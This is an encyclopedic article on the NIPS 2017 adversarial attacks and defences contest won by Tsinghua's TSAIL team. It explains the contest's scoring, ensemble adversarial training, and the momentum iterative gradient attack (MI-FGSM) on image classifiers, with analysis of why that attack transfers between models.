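# Tsinghua's win in the NIPS 2017 contest on adversarial attacks and defences

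## Adversarial examples in mid-2017

Google Brain, a deep-learning research group at Google, ran the NIPS 2017 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defences in connection with NIPS, a yearly machine-learning conference (called NeurIPS since 2018). In two tracks, entrants wrote programs that alter photographs slightly so that image classifiers mislabel them. In the third, they built classifiers meant to label the altered photographs correctly. The organisers ran the attacks against the defences and counted the mistakes. A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose members included Jun Zhu and Xiaolin Hu, entered as TSAIL and won all three tracks. Its methods addressed problems that other researchers had described over the previous four years.

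An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network choose a wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a classifier still identified about half of the digits correctly when ordinary noise left them hardly readable, but adversarial changes about fifteen times weaker reduced accuracy to zero. Images made to fool one network often fooled others, even networks trained on a separate half of the data. This effect, called transfer, varied widely, with error rates from 2% to 87% across pairs of MNIST models.

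Comparing attacks requires a limit on how much they may change an image. The usual limit is the perturbation budget, ε, the most that any pixel value may change. On the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files, ε = 16 lets each colour value of each pixel rise or fall by up to 16. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept most of its experiments at or below ε = 16 because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

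A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong label that the attacker chose. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's parameters, and in a black-box attack the attacker does not. Definitions differ on whether a black-box attacker may send the model images and see its answers. The US standards agency NIST (2025) allows this, but the contest did not. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the organisers' report (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), calls this harder setting "black box without probing". The attacker must then rely on a transfer attack, which means computing an adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose parameters the attacker has, and hoping that the unseen model makes the same mistake.

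Most of the models in question were classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They came from two families of deep networks, Google's Inception and Microsoft's ResNet, which anyone could download already trained. ResNets are named by their number of layers (ResNet-50, ResNet-152) and Inception networks by their version (v3, v4). Inception ResNet v2 combines the two designs. Each network computes one raw score, called a logit, per category, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

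### One step or many

The simplest attack in use in 2017 was the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original image, y is its true label and x* is the adversarial image. J is the loss, which training reduces. For these classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y, so it is small when the model is confidently right. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for every colour value in the image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every colour value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.

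Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes matter because networks behave in a largely linear way. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε, with the signs chosen to match the weights, shifts the output by εmn. With ε fixed, the shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph at the size Inception v3 takes has more than a quarter of a million colour values.

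The iterative version, I-FGSM, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced in the physical-world paper as the "basic iterative method", takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

$$x^*_0 = x, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y))\big\}$$

The subscript t counts the steps and α is the step size. Clip keeps each value within ε of the original image and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps with α = 1 and ε = 16. A targeted attack replaces y with the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that label. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, is the same procedure started from a random point within the budget.

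Taking more steps makes an attack stronger against the model that supplies the gradients, but may not make it stronger against other models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made adversarial images on one Inception v3 network and tested them on a second, identical in design but trained from a different random initialization. They used 1,000 photographs and ε = 16. Besides FGSM and I-FGSM, they tried an iterative attack aimed at the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

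| Attack | Error on the first network | Transfer rate to the second | Error on the second, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 100% | 13% | 32% |

The transfer rate is the share of images that fooled the second network among those that fooled the first. This measure completely reverses the order of the attacks. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods overfit to the parameters of one network, but said they had not studied this further. They still concluded that "single-step attacks are the best for mounting black-box attacks", in which the attacker has no access to the target network.

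The case looks weaker in the last column, where an attacker who submits every image gets 52% errors with FGSM and 51% with I-FGSM. Both figures include photographs that the second network would have got wrong anyway, which make up over a fifth of the total. The gap is wider, 28% against 17%, under a stricter test that counts an error only when the true label is missing from the model's five best guesses. So the trade-off was real, but for plain I-FGSM its size depended a good deal on the definition of an error.

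The Tsinghua team also found that an iterative attack could transfer less well than a single-step one. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), which presents their momentum attack, FGSM examples computed on Inception v3 fooled that model 72.3% of the time and Inception v4 28.2% of the time. I-FGSM examples fooled Inception v3 every time but Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time. According to the team, FGSM "underfits" the surrogate, Inception v3, because it relies on a linear approximation over too long a distance, while I-FGSM greedily follows the surrogate's gradient into a poor local maximum that other models do not share.

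### Adversarial training and masked gradients

The leading defence was adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data and keeps making new ones as the model changes. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical with FGSM, which needs only one gradient per image. On MNIST, adversarial training cut one network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Kurakin and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet with an Inception v3 network, replacing half the images in each training batch with adversarial ones. Accuracy against single-step attacks at ε = 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to the 77.6% the same network scored on clean images. But the network scored only 1.5% against the iterative attack aimed at the least likely label. Training on iterative examples instead took more computation, and they found no benefit from it.

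Mądry and colleagues got better results on smaller images. They framed training as a min–max problem, seeking the parameters that give the lowest loss under the worst perturbation an adversary could choose within the budget, and used PGD to approximate that perturbation. Their networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 (a set of tiny colour photographs) against the strongest attacks they tried. But every extra attack step adds a full gradient computation to training, and *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) was the first to scale the procedure to ImageNet, using 53 machines in parallel. In practice, anyone hardening an ImageNet classifier in mid-2017 trained it on single-step attacks.

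That seemed tolerable for black-box use. Kurakin and colleagues said roughly that if iterative attacks do not transfer, a model that resists single-step attacks should be fairly safe from an attacker who cannot see inside it.

The flaw in the argument is gradient masking. A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker without moving the boundaries between the classes by much, so the model's errors remain but are harder to find. An attacker with a surrogate model does not need the defended model's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an MNIST classifier that was trained on adversarial examples with small perturbations and then attacked with perturbations twice as large. Examples computed on the defended classifier itself fooled it 10% of the time, while examples computed on a surrogate fooled it 39% of the time. Transfer attacks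 are normally weaker than white-box attacks, so when one does better, something is wrong with the gradients. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) warned more generally that transfer can get round any defence that hides gradients without correcting the underlying errors.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that single-step adversarial training unintentionally masks gradients. The training examples are computed from the model's own gradient, so the model can reduce its loss on them in two ways. It can become robust, or its loss surface can curve so sharply around each image that the gradient there doesn't point in a useful direction and the examples are weak. The second had happened in the networks they examined. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 26.6% when attacked with a single step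 computed on that same network, and 36.3% when the step was computed on an ordinary Inception v4. The error rate rose to 64.8% when the attacker first took a small random step to leave the sharply curved region, then followed the network's own gradient.

Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, generates some of the adversarial examples from other models that are already trained and fixed. A model in training can weaken the examples generated from its own gradients, but it cannot affect the gradients of a fixed model. The source of the examples alternates from batch to batch between the model itself and one of the outside models. Tramèr and colleagues trained three networks this way: two copies of Inception v3, one with two outside models and one with three, and an Inception ResNet v2, which later served as a baseline defence in the contest.

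To test the defended models, they computed five kinds of attack on three other networks that had played no part in the training, and recorded each model's worst result. For Inception ResNet v2, the worst-case error was 44.4% with ordinary training, 34.5% with single-step adversarial training and 27.0% with the ensemble method, against about 20% on clean images. The gain did not extend to white-box attacks. Iterative attacks computed on the new models still broke them, and single-step attacks caused more errors than they had after single-step adversarial training, with error rates of 26.0% instead of 21.4% for Inception ResNet v2 and 43.3% instead of 26.6% for the Inception v3 with three outside models. Still, the ensemble method was the best protection ImageNet classifiers had against transferred attacks.

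In these tests, FGSM transferred most strongly, and the iterative attacks, including PGD, did worse. This agreed with the advice from the year before, but it also meant that the new defence had been tested against strong iterative attacks only in a form that transferred badly.

### Several surrogates at once

Researchers already knew a way to improve transfer. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) reasoned that an image that fools several models at once is more likely to fool another. They took five ImageNet classifiers (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet), averaged the output probabilities of four, and ran 100 steps of an optimiser against the average. They then tested transfer on the fifth, the hold-out model. They repeated this with each model held out in turn, on 100 photographs.

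When targeted examples were computed on a single model, another model gave them the chosen label at most 4% of the time. With four surrogates, the hold-out model gave the chosen label for between 11% and 46% of the images. Non-targeted attacks on four surrogates reduced the hold-out model's accuracy to 6% or less. Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing anything about its models or training data. By their subjective judgement, the service returned labels close to the target for 18% of the targeted images made on an ensemble, compared with 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone.

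Tramèr and colleagues tried the same idea against their new defences, attacking all three of their outside test networks together, and found it no stronger than attacking them one at a time. Three differences help reconcile this result with that of Liu and colleagues. First, Liu and colleagues allowed larger changes. Under a budget of 16, the root-mean-square change to an image cannot exceed 16, and theirs was about 17 for the non-targeted ensemble attacks and about 30 for the targeted ones. Second, their success came from many steps of optimisation. When they made targeted examples with a single gradient step on the ensemble, transfer was no better than from one model. They attributed this partly to the gradients of different networks being nearly at right angles to one another, so that a single step along the combined gradient hardly followed any of them. Third, their targets were ordinary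 classifiers with no adversarial training. Nobody had yet shown that an ensemble attack could get past ensemble adversarial training within a budget of 16.

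## How the contest was run and scored

Results like these were hard to reconcile, partly because each research group chose both the attacks and the defences in its own experiments. An attack could succeed because the group had implemented the defence badly, and a defence could hold because its builders had missed the right attack. Ian Goodfellow, one of the three organisers at Google Brain, gave this as a reason why adversarial machine learning is "more difficult to study than conventional machine learning", as quoted in Futurism's *Google’s AI Fight Club Will Train Systems to Defend Against Future Cyberattacks* (2017).

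The organisers wanted a test that did not depend on one group's choices. Kurakin and colleagues write in their report on the contest that a normal classifier needs only a test set that resembles its training data, whereas an attacker can send a defence any input. A proof would establish that a defence is robust, but deep networks are hard to analyse mathematically. A contest would provide less certainty than a proof but more than an ordinary test set, because independent teams would build the attacks and defences, all trying to win.

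The conference held its first competition track that year and accepted five of 23 proposals, according to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017). Other contests in the track offered up to $10,000 or Nvidia hardware, but this one offered no money. The organisers, Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio, instead invited the top teams to present at the conference on 8 December 2017. Several of these teams also became co-authors of the contest report, so each winning method in it is described by the team that built it.

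TSAIL had six members, all from Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology: Yinpeng Dong, Fangzhou Liao, Ming Liang, Tianyu Pang, Jun Zhu and Xiaolin Hu. The report lists the same six for the defence and for both attacks. Dong, Liao and Pang gave the talks on all three entries, according to the conference programme, *Competition I* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017).

The organisers announced the contest in May 2017, opened it on 4 July and took final entries until 1 October. They held optional development rounds on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September, which did not count towards the result. In these rounds, teams could test their programs on 1,000 images that the organisers had already released. The final round used 5,000 images that no entrant had seen. The final field had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*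 (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), a proposal for a follow-up contest, gives the number of people behind these entries as 153, 107 and 187 respectively. The three groups overlap because a team could enter more than one track.

### One evaluation, step by step

The organisers wanted photographs that entrants could not have trained on but that existing ImageNet classifiers could handle. They collected images that had not appeared in any public dataset, had a pretrained classifier label them, and checked the labels by hand. Tramèr and colleagues describe the test data as a deliberately "easy" subset of ImageNet. The accounts disagree on the images' source, but the images were certainly easy. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, found that an ordinary Inception v3 mislabelled only 3.1% of the contest's 1,000 development images, although it gets over a fifth of the standard ImageNet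 test images wrong. Few of the errors in the contest can therefore have come from photographs that were already hard to classify.

For the final, the organisers divided the 5,000 images into 50 batches of 100 and randomly chose a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each batch. The average budget was about 10, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from published experiments that used a budget of 16 for every image. Entrants seem to have prepared for more possible budgets. Sharma and colleagues write that the budget could be any whole number from 4 to 16, and one of the top attack teams trained its program for all thirteen values.

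Next, the organisers ran every attack on every batch. Each attack received the images and the budget, and targeted attacks also received a target label for each image. Non-targeted attacks did not receive the true labels, although the usual formulas for such attacks require them. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, instead used the label that an available classifier gave the original image. The photographs were easy to classify, so this label must nearly always have been right.

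Each program had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per image, including startup time, on a machine with an Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics processor. If a program overran, the system stopped it and moved on to the next batch, and the program received no points for unfinished images. The time limit seriously constrained iterative attacks. Each step requires a gradient from every surrogate model, so an attacker who added surrogates had to take fewer steps. TSAIL's non-targeted attack used 423 of the 500 seconds on its median batch.

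The limit did not apply to preparation. Akiba recounts in *NIPS'17 Adversarial Learning Competition* that a team from the Japanese company Preferred Networks used 128 graphics processors beforehand to train a neural network that turns a photograph into an adversarial example in a single pass. The attack took a median of 76 seconds per batch and came fourth in the non-targeted track.

The organisers then clipped each returned image so that no colour value differed from the original by more than the budget. Finally, they ran every defence on every batch of altered images, again with 500 seconds per batch. With 156 attacks, 107 defences and 5,000 images, that meant about 83 million classifications if every program finished. The work ran on 100 virtual machines in Google's cloud, with each entry in its own container to protect the system from malicious code.

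All the attacks ran before any of the defences, so no attack could query a defence. Each attack made only one altered copy of each photograph, which was used against every defence. Brendel and colleagues, who include Kurakin, later wrote that defending against such unspecific attacks is "much simpler" than resisting attacks tailored to one model. Their 2018 contest let attacks send each model a limited number of images and receive its decisions.

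### Average and worst-case scores

An attack earned a point each time it fooled a defence on an image, and a defence earned a point for each altered image it labelled correctly. The organisers divided the points by the number of trials to get the average score, which decided the ranking. For a non-targeted attack a and a defence d, the average scores are

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k\big], \qquad S(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

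N is the number of images (5,000 in the final), Iₖ is the k-th image and yₖ is its true label. A bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. D and A are the sets of defences and attacks that processed every image, and A includes both targeted and non-targeted attacks. The organisers excluded programs that crashed or ran out of time, so that nobody gained or lost points through an opponent's crash. For a targeted attack, the bracket equals 1 only if the defence gives the target label.

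After the contest the organisers also computed a worst-case score, which replaces the average over opponents with the single hardest one:

$$W(a) = \frac{1}{N}\min_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k\big], \qquad W(d) = \frac{1}{N}\min_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

The organisers entered their own baselines. The best was FGSM in the non-targeted track and the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 in the defence track. In the table, the points and the two scores come from Kurakin and colleagues, and the other rows are calculations from those figures.

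| | FGSM attack | Ensemble-trained defence |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 181,860 | 560,358 |
| Average score | 0.3464 | 0.7729 |
| Trials (points ÷ average score) | 525,000 | 725,000 |
| Opponents counted (trials ÷ 5,000) | 105 of 107 defences | 145 of 156 attacks |
| Points per opponent, on average | 1,732 | 3,865 |
| Worst-case score | 0.0174 | 0.0186 |
| Points against the hardest opponent | 87 | 93 |

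By this arithmetic, two defences and eleven attacks dropped out of the scoring because they failed on some images. The runners-up in the defence track wrote that their classifier had faced 156 attacks, but their points and score also imply 145.

Against the defence that resisted it best, FGSM caused errors on 87 of the 5,000 images. A good classifier makes about as many errors on unaltered photographs, so the attack had almost no effect there. The ensemble-trained defence classified more than three quarters of its images correctly on average, but at least one attack reduced that to 93 of 5,000.

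The two scores can rank entries very differently. Rafael Moraes's defence had the highest worst-case score, 53.6%, but ranked 24th on the average. The average also depends on which attacks are entered, because every weak attack raises the score of nearly every defence. One participant recalculated the attack ranking with a method like PageRank, in which an entry's score depends on the strength of the opponents it beats. According to Akiba, this put the Preferred Networks attack first instead of fourth.

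The defence score counted both targeted and non-targeted attacks. If a targeted attack produced a wrong label other than its target, the attack scored nothing, but the defence still lost a point. The organisers considered targeted attacks much weaker than non-targeted ones, and 65 of the 156 entries were targeted, so including them probably raised the defence averages.

For security, the worst-case score is the more relevant of the two, since a real attacker would use the best attack available rather than a random one. But it covers only the attacks submitted by 1 October, none of which could query its target, and a better attack could only have lowered the score.

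### The baseline that everyone could download

Tramèr and colleagues report that the ensemble-trained defence came first among 70 submissions in the first development round, scoring 95.3% against 89.9% for the next best. It scored 97.9% on the same kind of images without any attack, so the attacks of early August lowered its score by less than three percentage points. Two of the contest's organisers, Kurakin and Goodfellow, were co-authors of the method.

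Tramèr and colleagues then released the network to the public. The file that one team used bears the date 18 August 2017, about six weeks before the deadline. From then on, any attacker could compute gradients on it directly. In the final it scored 77.3% and would have placed 56th. (TSAIL's winning defence happened to score 95.3% in the final, the same figure as the baseline in the first round, but against a different and stronger set of attacks.)

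The attacks improved from round to round, which must explain some of the fall but can hardly explain the worst-case score of 1.86%. In Tramèr and colleagues' own tests, transferred attacks had caused errors on at most 27% of images. An attack that causes errors on 98% of easier images, at a lower average budget, almost certainly used the network itself as a surrogate.

Defenders also had good reason to use the released network, because training it had taken 50 machines and few entrants could have done the same in the time available. Most of the final defences built on it, according to Tramèr and colleagues. Cihang Xie of Johns Hopkins University and four colleagues, who came second, randomly resized each image and randomly padded it with zeros, then averaged the released network's predictions over 30 such versions. Moraes perturbed the images at random before passing them to the same network.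 Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who came fourth, smoothed each image with a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of a small neighbourhood, and averaged the predictions of several publicly available, adversarially trained networks.

Attackers could anticipate which classifiers defenders would use. According to Sharma and colleagues, TSAIL picked its surrogate models mainly by how likely they were to appear inside the defences. Against a defence like Xie's, the attacker knew every parameter of the classifier but not the processing in front of it. So although the contest was formally black-box, attacks on many of the defences were white-box against the main component, and only the defender's additions were unknown.

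Huang's experiments give an idea of how much this knowledge helped. At a budget of 16, the non-targeted attack fooled the released Inception ResNet v2, which was among its surrogates, on 87% of images. It fooled the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, which Huang had held out, on 63% and 58%. The networks' different designs are unlikely to explain the gap, because the Inception ResNet v2 had resisted transferred attacks better than the other two in tests by Tramèr and colleagues.

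The added processing also improved the defence considerably. Xie's team scored 92.4% with a network that scored 77.3% on its own. Sharma and colleagues ran a shortened version of TSAIL's non-targeted attack while preparing for CAAD 2018, a successor contest with a budget of 32. The attack fooled the released network on 98.5% of the development images, but it fooled Xie's defence, which contains that network, on 71.5%.

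Brendel and colleagues concluded from the contest that ensemble adversarial training can effectively defend against current transfer attacks. The first round supports this claim, since attackers did not yet have the network trained this way. In the final, when they did have it, the network used alone finished in the middle of the field. The successful defences that used it had added something the attackers did not have.

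The rules required entrants to make their programs open source, and after the contest anyone could download the winning attacks and defences. The entrants in CAAD 2018 started from this code, and researchers could test the 2017 defences with full knowledge of how they worked.

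## The momentum attack

Both of TSAIL's winning attacks use the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). The team posted a first preprint, *Discovering Adversarial Examples with Momentum*, on 17 October 2017, just over two weeks after the contest closed. It renamed the paper *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* and published it in 2018 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. All the contest entrants except Ming Liang are among the CVPR version's seven authors, with Hang Su and Jianguo Li.

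### The algorithm

I-FGSM chooses each step from the latest gradient alone. MI-FGSM takes equally small steps but chooses them from a running sum of all the gradients so far. The attacker picks a number of steps T and sets the step size to α = ε/T. The attack starts from the original image, x*₀ = x, and an empty sum, g₀ = 0, and repeats two updates T times:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

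The first update divides the new gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. It then multiplies the old sum by a decay factor μ and adds the divided gradient. The second update moves every colour value up or down by α = ε/T, according to the sign of the new sum. Since T steps of ε/T cannot add up to more than ε, the image stays within the budget without clipping, and the program only has to keep values between 0 and 255. A colour value changes by the full ε only if all T steps go in the same direction.

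The running sum comes from optimisation theory, where Boris Polyak introduced it in 1964 as the "heavy ball" method. A heavy ball rolling over uneven ground keeps much of its velocity when the slope changes, so small bumps do not stop it. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, describe MI-FGSM as Polyak's method with a sign step added. They point out that with this step the method is no longer guaranteed to converge, even on simple convex problems.

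Dong and colleagues normalise the gradient because they noticed that its scale varies from step to step. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient is tiny while the model gives the correct class a high probability and grows as that probability falls, so a sum of raw gradients would mostly reflect the later ones. Normalising gives each gradient the same total magnitude when it is added to the sum. It would make no difference in I-FGSM, which uses only the gradient's signs, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change them.

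The decay factor μ sets how much weight old gradients keep. A gradient from k steps ago has weight μᵏ. With μ = 0, only the latest gradient counts and the attack is I-FGSM. With μ = 1, all normalised gradients count equally. Above 1, older gradients outweigh newer ones, and for a very large μ the first gradient determines every step, so the attack becomes FGSM.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, the attack takes three steps, and the raw gradients are (4, 1), (−1, 1) and (2, 1).

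| Step | Normalised gradient | Running sum, μ = 1 | I-FGSM moves | MI-FGSM moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.80, 0.20) | up, up | up, up |
| 2 | (−0.50, 0.50) | (0.30, 0.70) | down, up | up, up |
| 3 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.97, 1.03) | up, up | up, up |
| Total change | | | ε/3, ε | ε, ε |

I-FGSM moves the first pixel up, down and up again, so the pixel ends a third of the way to the limit. With momentum, both sums stay positive and both pixels reach the limit. This depends on μ. At 0.5, the first pixel's sum after two steps would be −0.1 and the pixel would step back, while any μ above 0.625 keeps it moving up.

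The result also depends on the normalisation. If the first gradient had been a hundred times smaller, (0.04, 0.01), the raw total after two steps would be (−0.96, 1.01) and the first pixel would change in the opposite direction. The normalised total would stay the same.

The example is simplified, because real gradients depend on the steps already taken. The two attacks take the same first step, so their second gradients are the same. Their images differ after the second step, so their third gradients would differ too.

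Dong and colleagues also give a version for a limit on the L2 norm of the change, its ordinary Euclidean length, instead of the largest change to any one value. The running sum stays as it is, but the sign disappears. Each step follows the sum itself, scaled to a fixed length:

$$x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \frac{g_{t+1}}{\lVert g_{t+1}\rVert_2}$$

### Tests with one surrogate

For their main tests, Dong and colleagues chose 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, spread over its 1,000 categories. All seven of their test models classified these photographs correctly before the attack, so the attack caused every error. Four of the models were ordinary classifiers (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-152), and three were the ensemble-trained networks of Tramèr and colleagues. The attacks used ε = 16, ten steps and μ = 1.

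Examples computed on Inception v3 with momentum fooled Inception v4 on 48.8% of the images, against 28.2% with FGSM and 22.8% with I-FGSM. For most pairs of models, momentum more than doubled the success rate of I-FGSM. It still fooled the surrogate almost every time, so attackers no longer had to choose between fooling the surrogate and transferring to other models.

The attack was much less effective against defended networks. Momentum examples made on Inception v3 fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 only 7.8% of the time, and no single surrogate raised that rate to 16%. Momentum alone would not have won the contest, and the team's entries combined it with the use of several surrogates at once.

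The results under the L2 limit have the same order. All the examples in this table come from Inception v3.

| Attack under the L2 limit | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 41.0% | 41.3% | 26.2% |
| Iterative | 39.9% | 27.5% | 10.9% |
| Iterative with momentum | 67.6% | 56.1% | 33.9% |

The rates are higher because the limit is looser. The team set it to 16√N, the length of a change that moves all N colour values by exactly 16. It allows every change that the usual budget does, as well as many that move some values much further. Momentum helps even without a sign step, which is the more useful finding.

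The team then varied the settings one at a time, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. As they raised μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, the success rate against each unseen model rose to a peak at about μ = 1 and then fell. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) repeats the test over the same range for seven iterative attacks and recommends a μ of 1.0 or 1.2 for most of them.

The two iterative methods differed more when the team varied the number of steps. With one step, both are identical to FGSM. As the number rose to ten, I-FGSM's success rate on unseen models fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. In a last test, the team attacked ResNet-152 with a fixed step size of 1 and raised the budget from 1 to 40. Success rates rose with the budget for all three methods, but fastest for MI-FGSM, so an attacker using it can reach a given success rate with a less visible change.

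### Better direction or larger change

Dong and colleagues offer two explanations. The main one is that momentum helps the attack escape the poor local maxima that trap I-FGSM. Different networks learn similar but not identical boundaries between classes, so near a given photograph a surrogate may have small pockets of error that other models lack. On this account, momentum carries the image past such a pocket towards a region where many models err.

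As evidence, the team measured the cosine similarity between successive updates, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average over the 1,000 images was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM.

The paper's other explanation, given in one sentence, is that steadier steps cancel one another less, so the total change has a larger L2 norm, which may help it transfer better. The example with two pixels shows how this happens.

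The authors also compare making an adversarial example to training a model. The surrogates correspond to the training data, and transfer to an unseen model corresponds to generalisation to unseen data. Momentum often helps trained networks generalise, so they find it reasonable to expect it to help adversarial examples transfer. The analogy suggested other training tricks to try, but it does not show which of the two explanations is right.

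The evidence from cosine similarity is weaker than it looks. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the raw gradients at different steps have a similarity close to zero, while the accumulated sums become similar after a few steps. But successive sums must become similar because they share most of their terms. If the gradients had equal length and were at right angles to one another, the similarity between the sums after t and t + 1 steps would be √(t/(t+1)), which is 0.71 at the start and 0.95 by the tenth step.

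Wang, Chen and colleagues also report that the similarity between the first and third sums is nearly 0.3 lower than that between the eighth and tenth, and conclude that the early steps are poorly aimed. However, the same calculation gives a difference of 0.32 for unrelated gradients. The measurements show that momentum straightens the path, as any averaging would, but not that a straighter path avoids the small regions where the surrogate is wrong.

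Similar arithmetic makes the size explanation look stronger than its one-sentence statement suggests. In the L2 version, if the gradients at ten steps were all at right angles, the total change without momentum would have a length of ε/√10, or 32% of the budget. With μ = 1 it would reach about 85%. Wang, Chen and colleagues measured real gradients as close to perpendicular, so the plain iterative attack probably leaves much of its budget unused.

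Tao, Long and colleagues found indirect evidence of the same thing. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and a budget of 8, I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 20.6% of images and MI-FGSM on 36.8%. They also measured distortion by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a neural network's representations of the altered and original images. Although both attacks had the same limit per pixel, the distance was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MI-FGSM.

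Larger perturbations cannot fully explain momentum's success, though, because FGSM changes every colour value by the full amount allowed, except where that would take it past 0 or 255, and still fooled Inception v4 far less often. Momentum must therefore also find a better direction than the first gradient gives. It is harder to tell whether its direction is better than I-FGSM's. One could test this by scaling each I-FGSM perturbation to the length of the corresponding momentum perturbation and comparing how well the two transfer, but Dong and colleagues report no such test.

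Wang, Ren and colleagues (*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, 2020) ran into this problem when they proposed a third explanation. They used the Shapley value, a tool from game theory, to measure how much each altered pixel contributes to fooling the surrogate. Two pixels interact if one contributes more, or less, when the other is altered too. Strong cooperation between pixels suggests that a perturbation is tailored to one network. They found, across pairs of networks, that perturbations with larger interactions transferred less well.

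They then wanted to prove that momentum lowers interactions, but they considered a direct comparison with I-FGSM unfair because the original momentum attack makes changes of a different size. They replaced the running sum with a running average and proved the result for that version, without a sign step. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), a follow-up, likewise leaves out the normalisation, the sign and the clipping. These proofs therefore apply to a simplified version of MI-FGSM. In the real attack, the sign turns even a tiny positive sum into a full step, which is largely why the total change is larger than I-FGSM's.

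A newer benchmark gives the interaction account little support. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, including the method Wang, Ren and colleagues built to penalise interactions directly. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, that method fooled Inception v3 on 36.2% of images and VGG-16 on 59.4%, compared with 37.4% and 57.9% for MI-FGSM. If interactions limited transfer, penalising them should have helped more. However, the benchmark used ten steps, while the original experiments used a hundred.

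### Too many steps

Dong and colleagues ran their attack for ten steps, which became the default for later attacks, according to *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) kept the step size fixed and ran the attacks for longer. Most methods improved until about 50 steps and then levelled off, but MI-FGSM and several methods based on it did best at ten steps and got worse after that.

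Zheng and colleagues blame "overaccumulation", in which the sum of past gradients grows so large that new ones barely change its direction, even when the image has changed enough that the new gradients would be a better guide. When they made the steps smaller, MI-FGSM's result at 50 steps nearly matched or beat its result at ten. Resetting the sum to zero every few steps had the same effect on a related attack. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) describes a similar decline for attacks on models that process video and sound together, where momentum reduces overfitting to the surrogate but the attack still gets stuck in a local optimum after enough steps.

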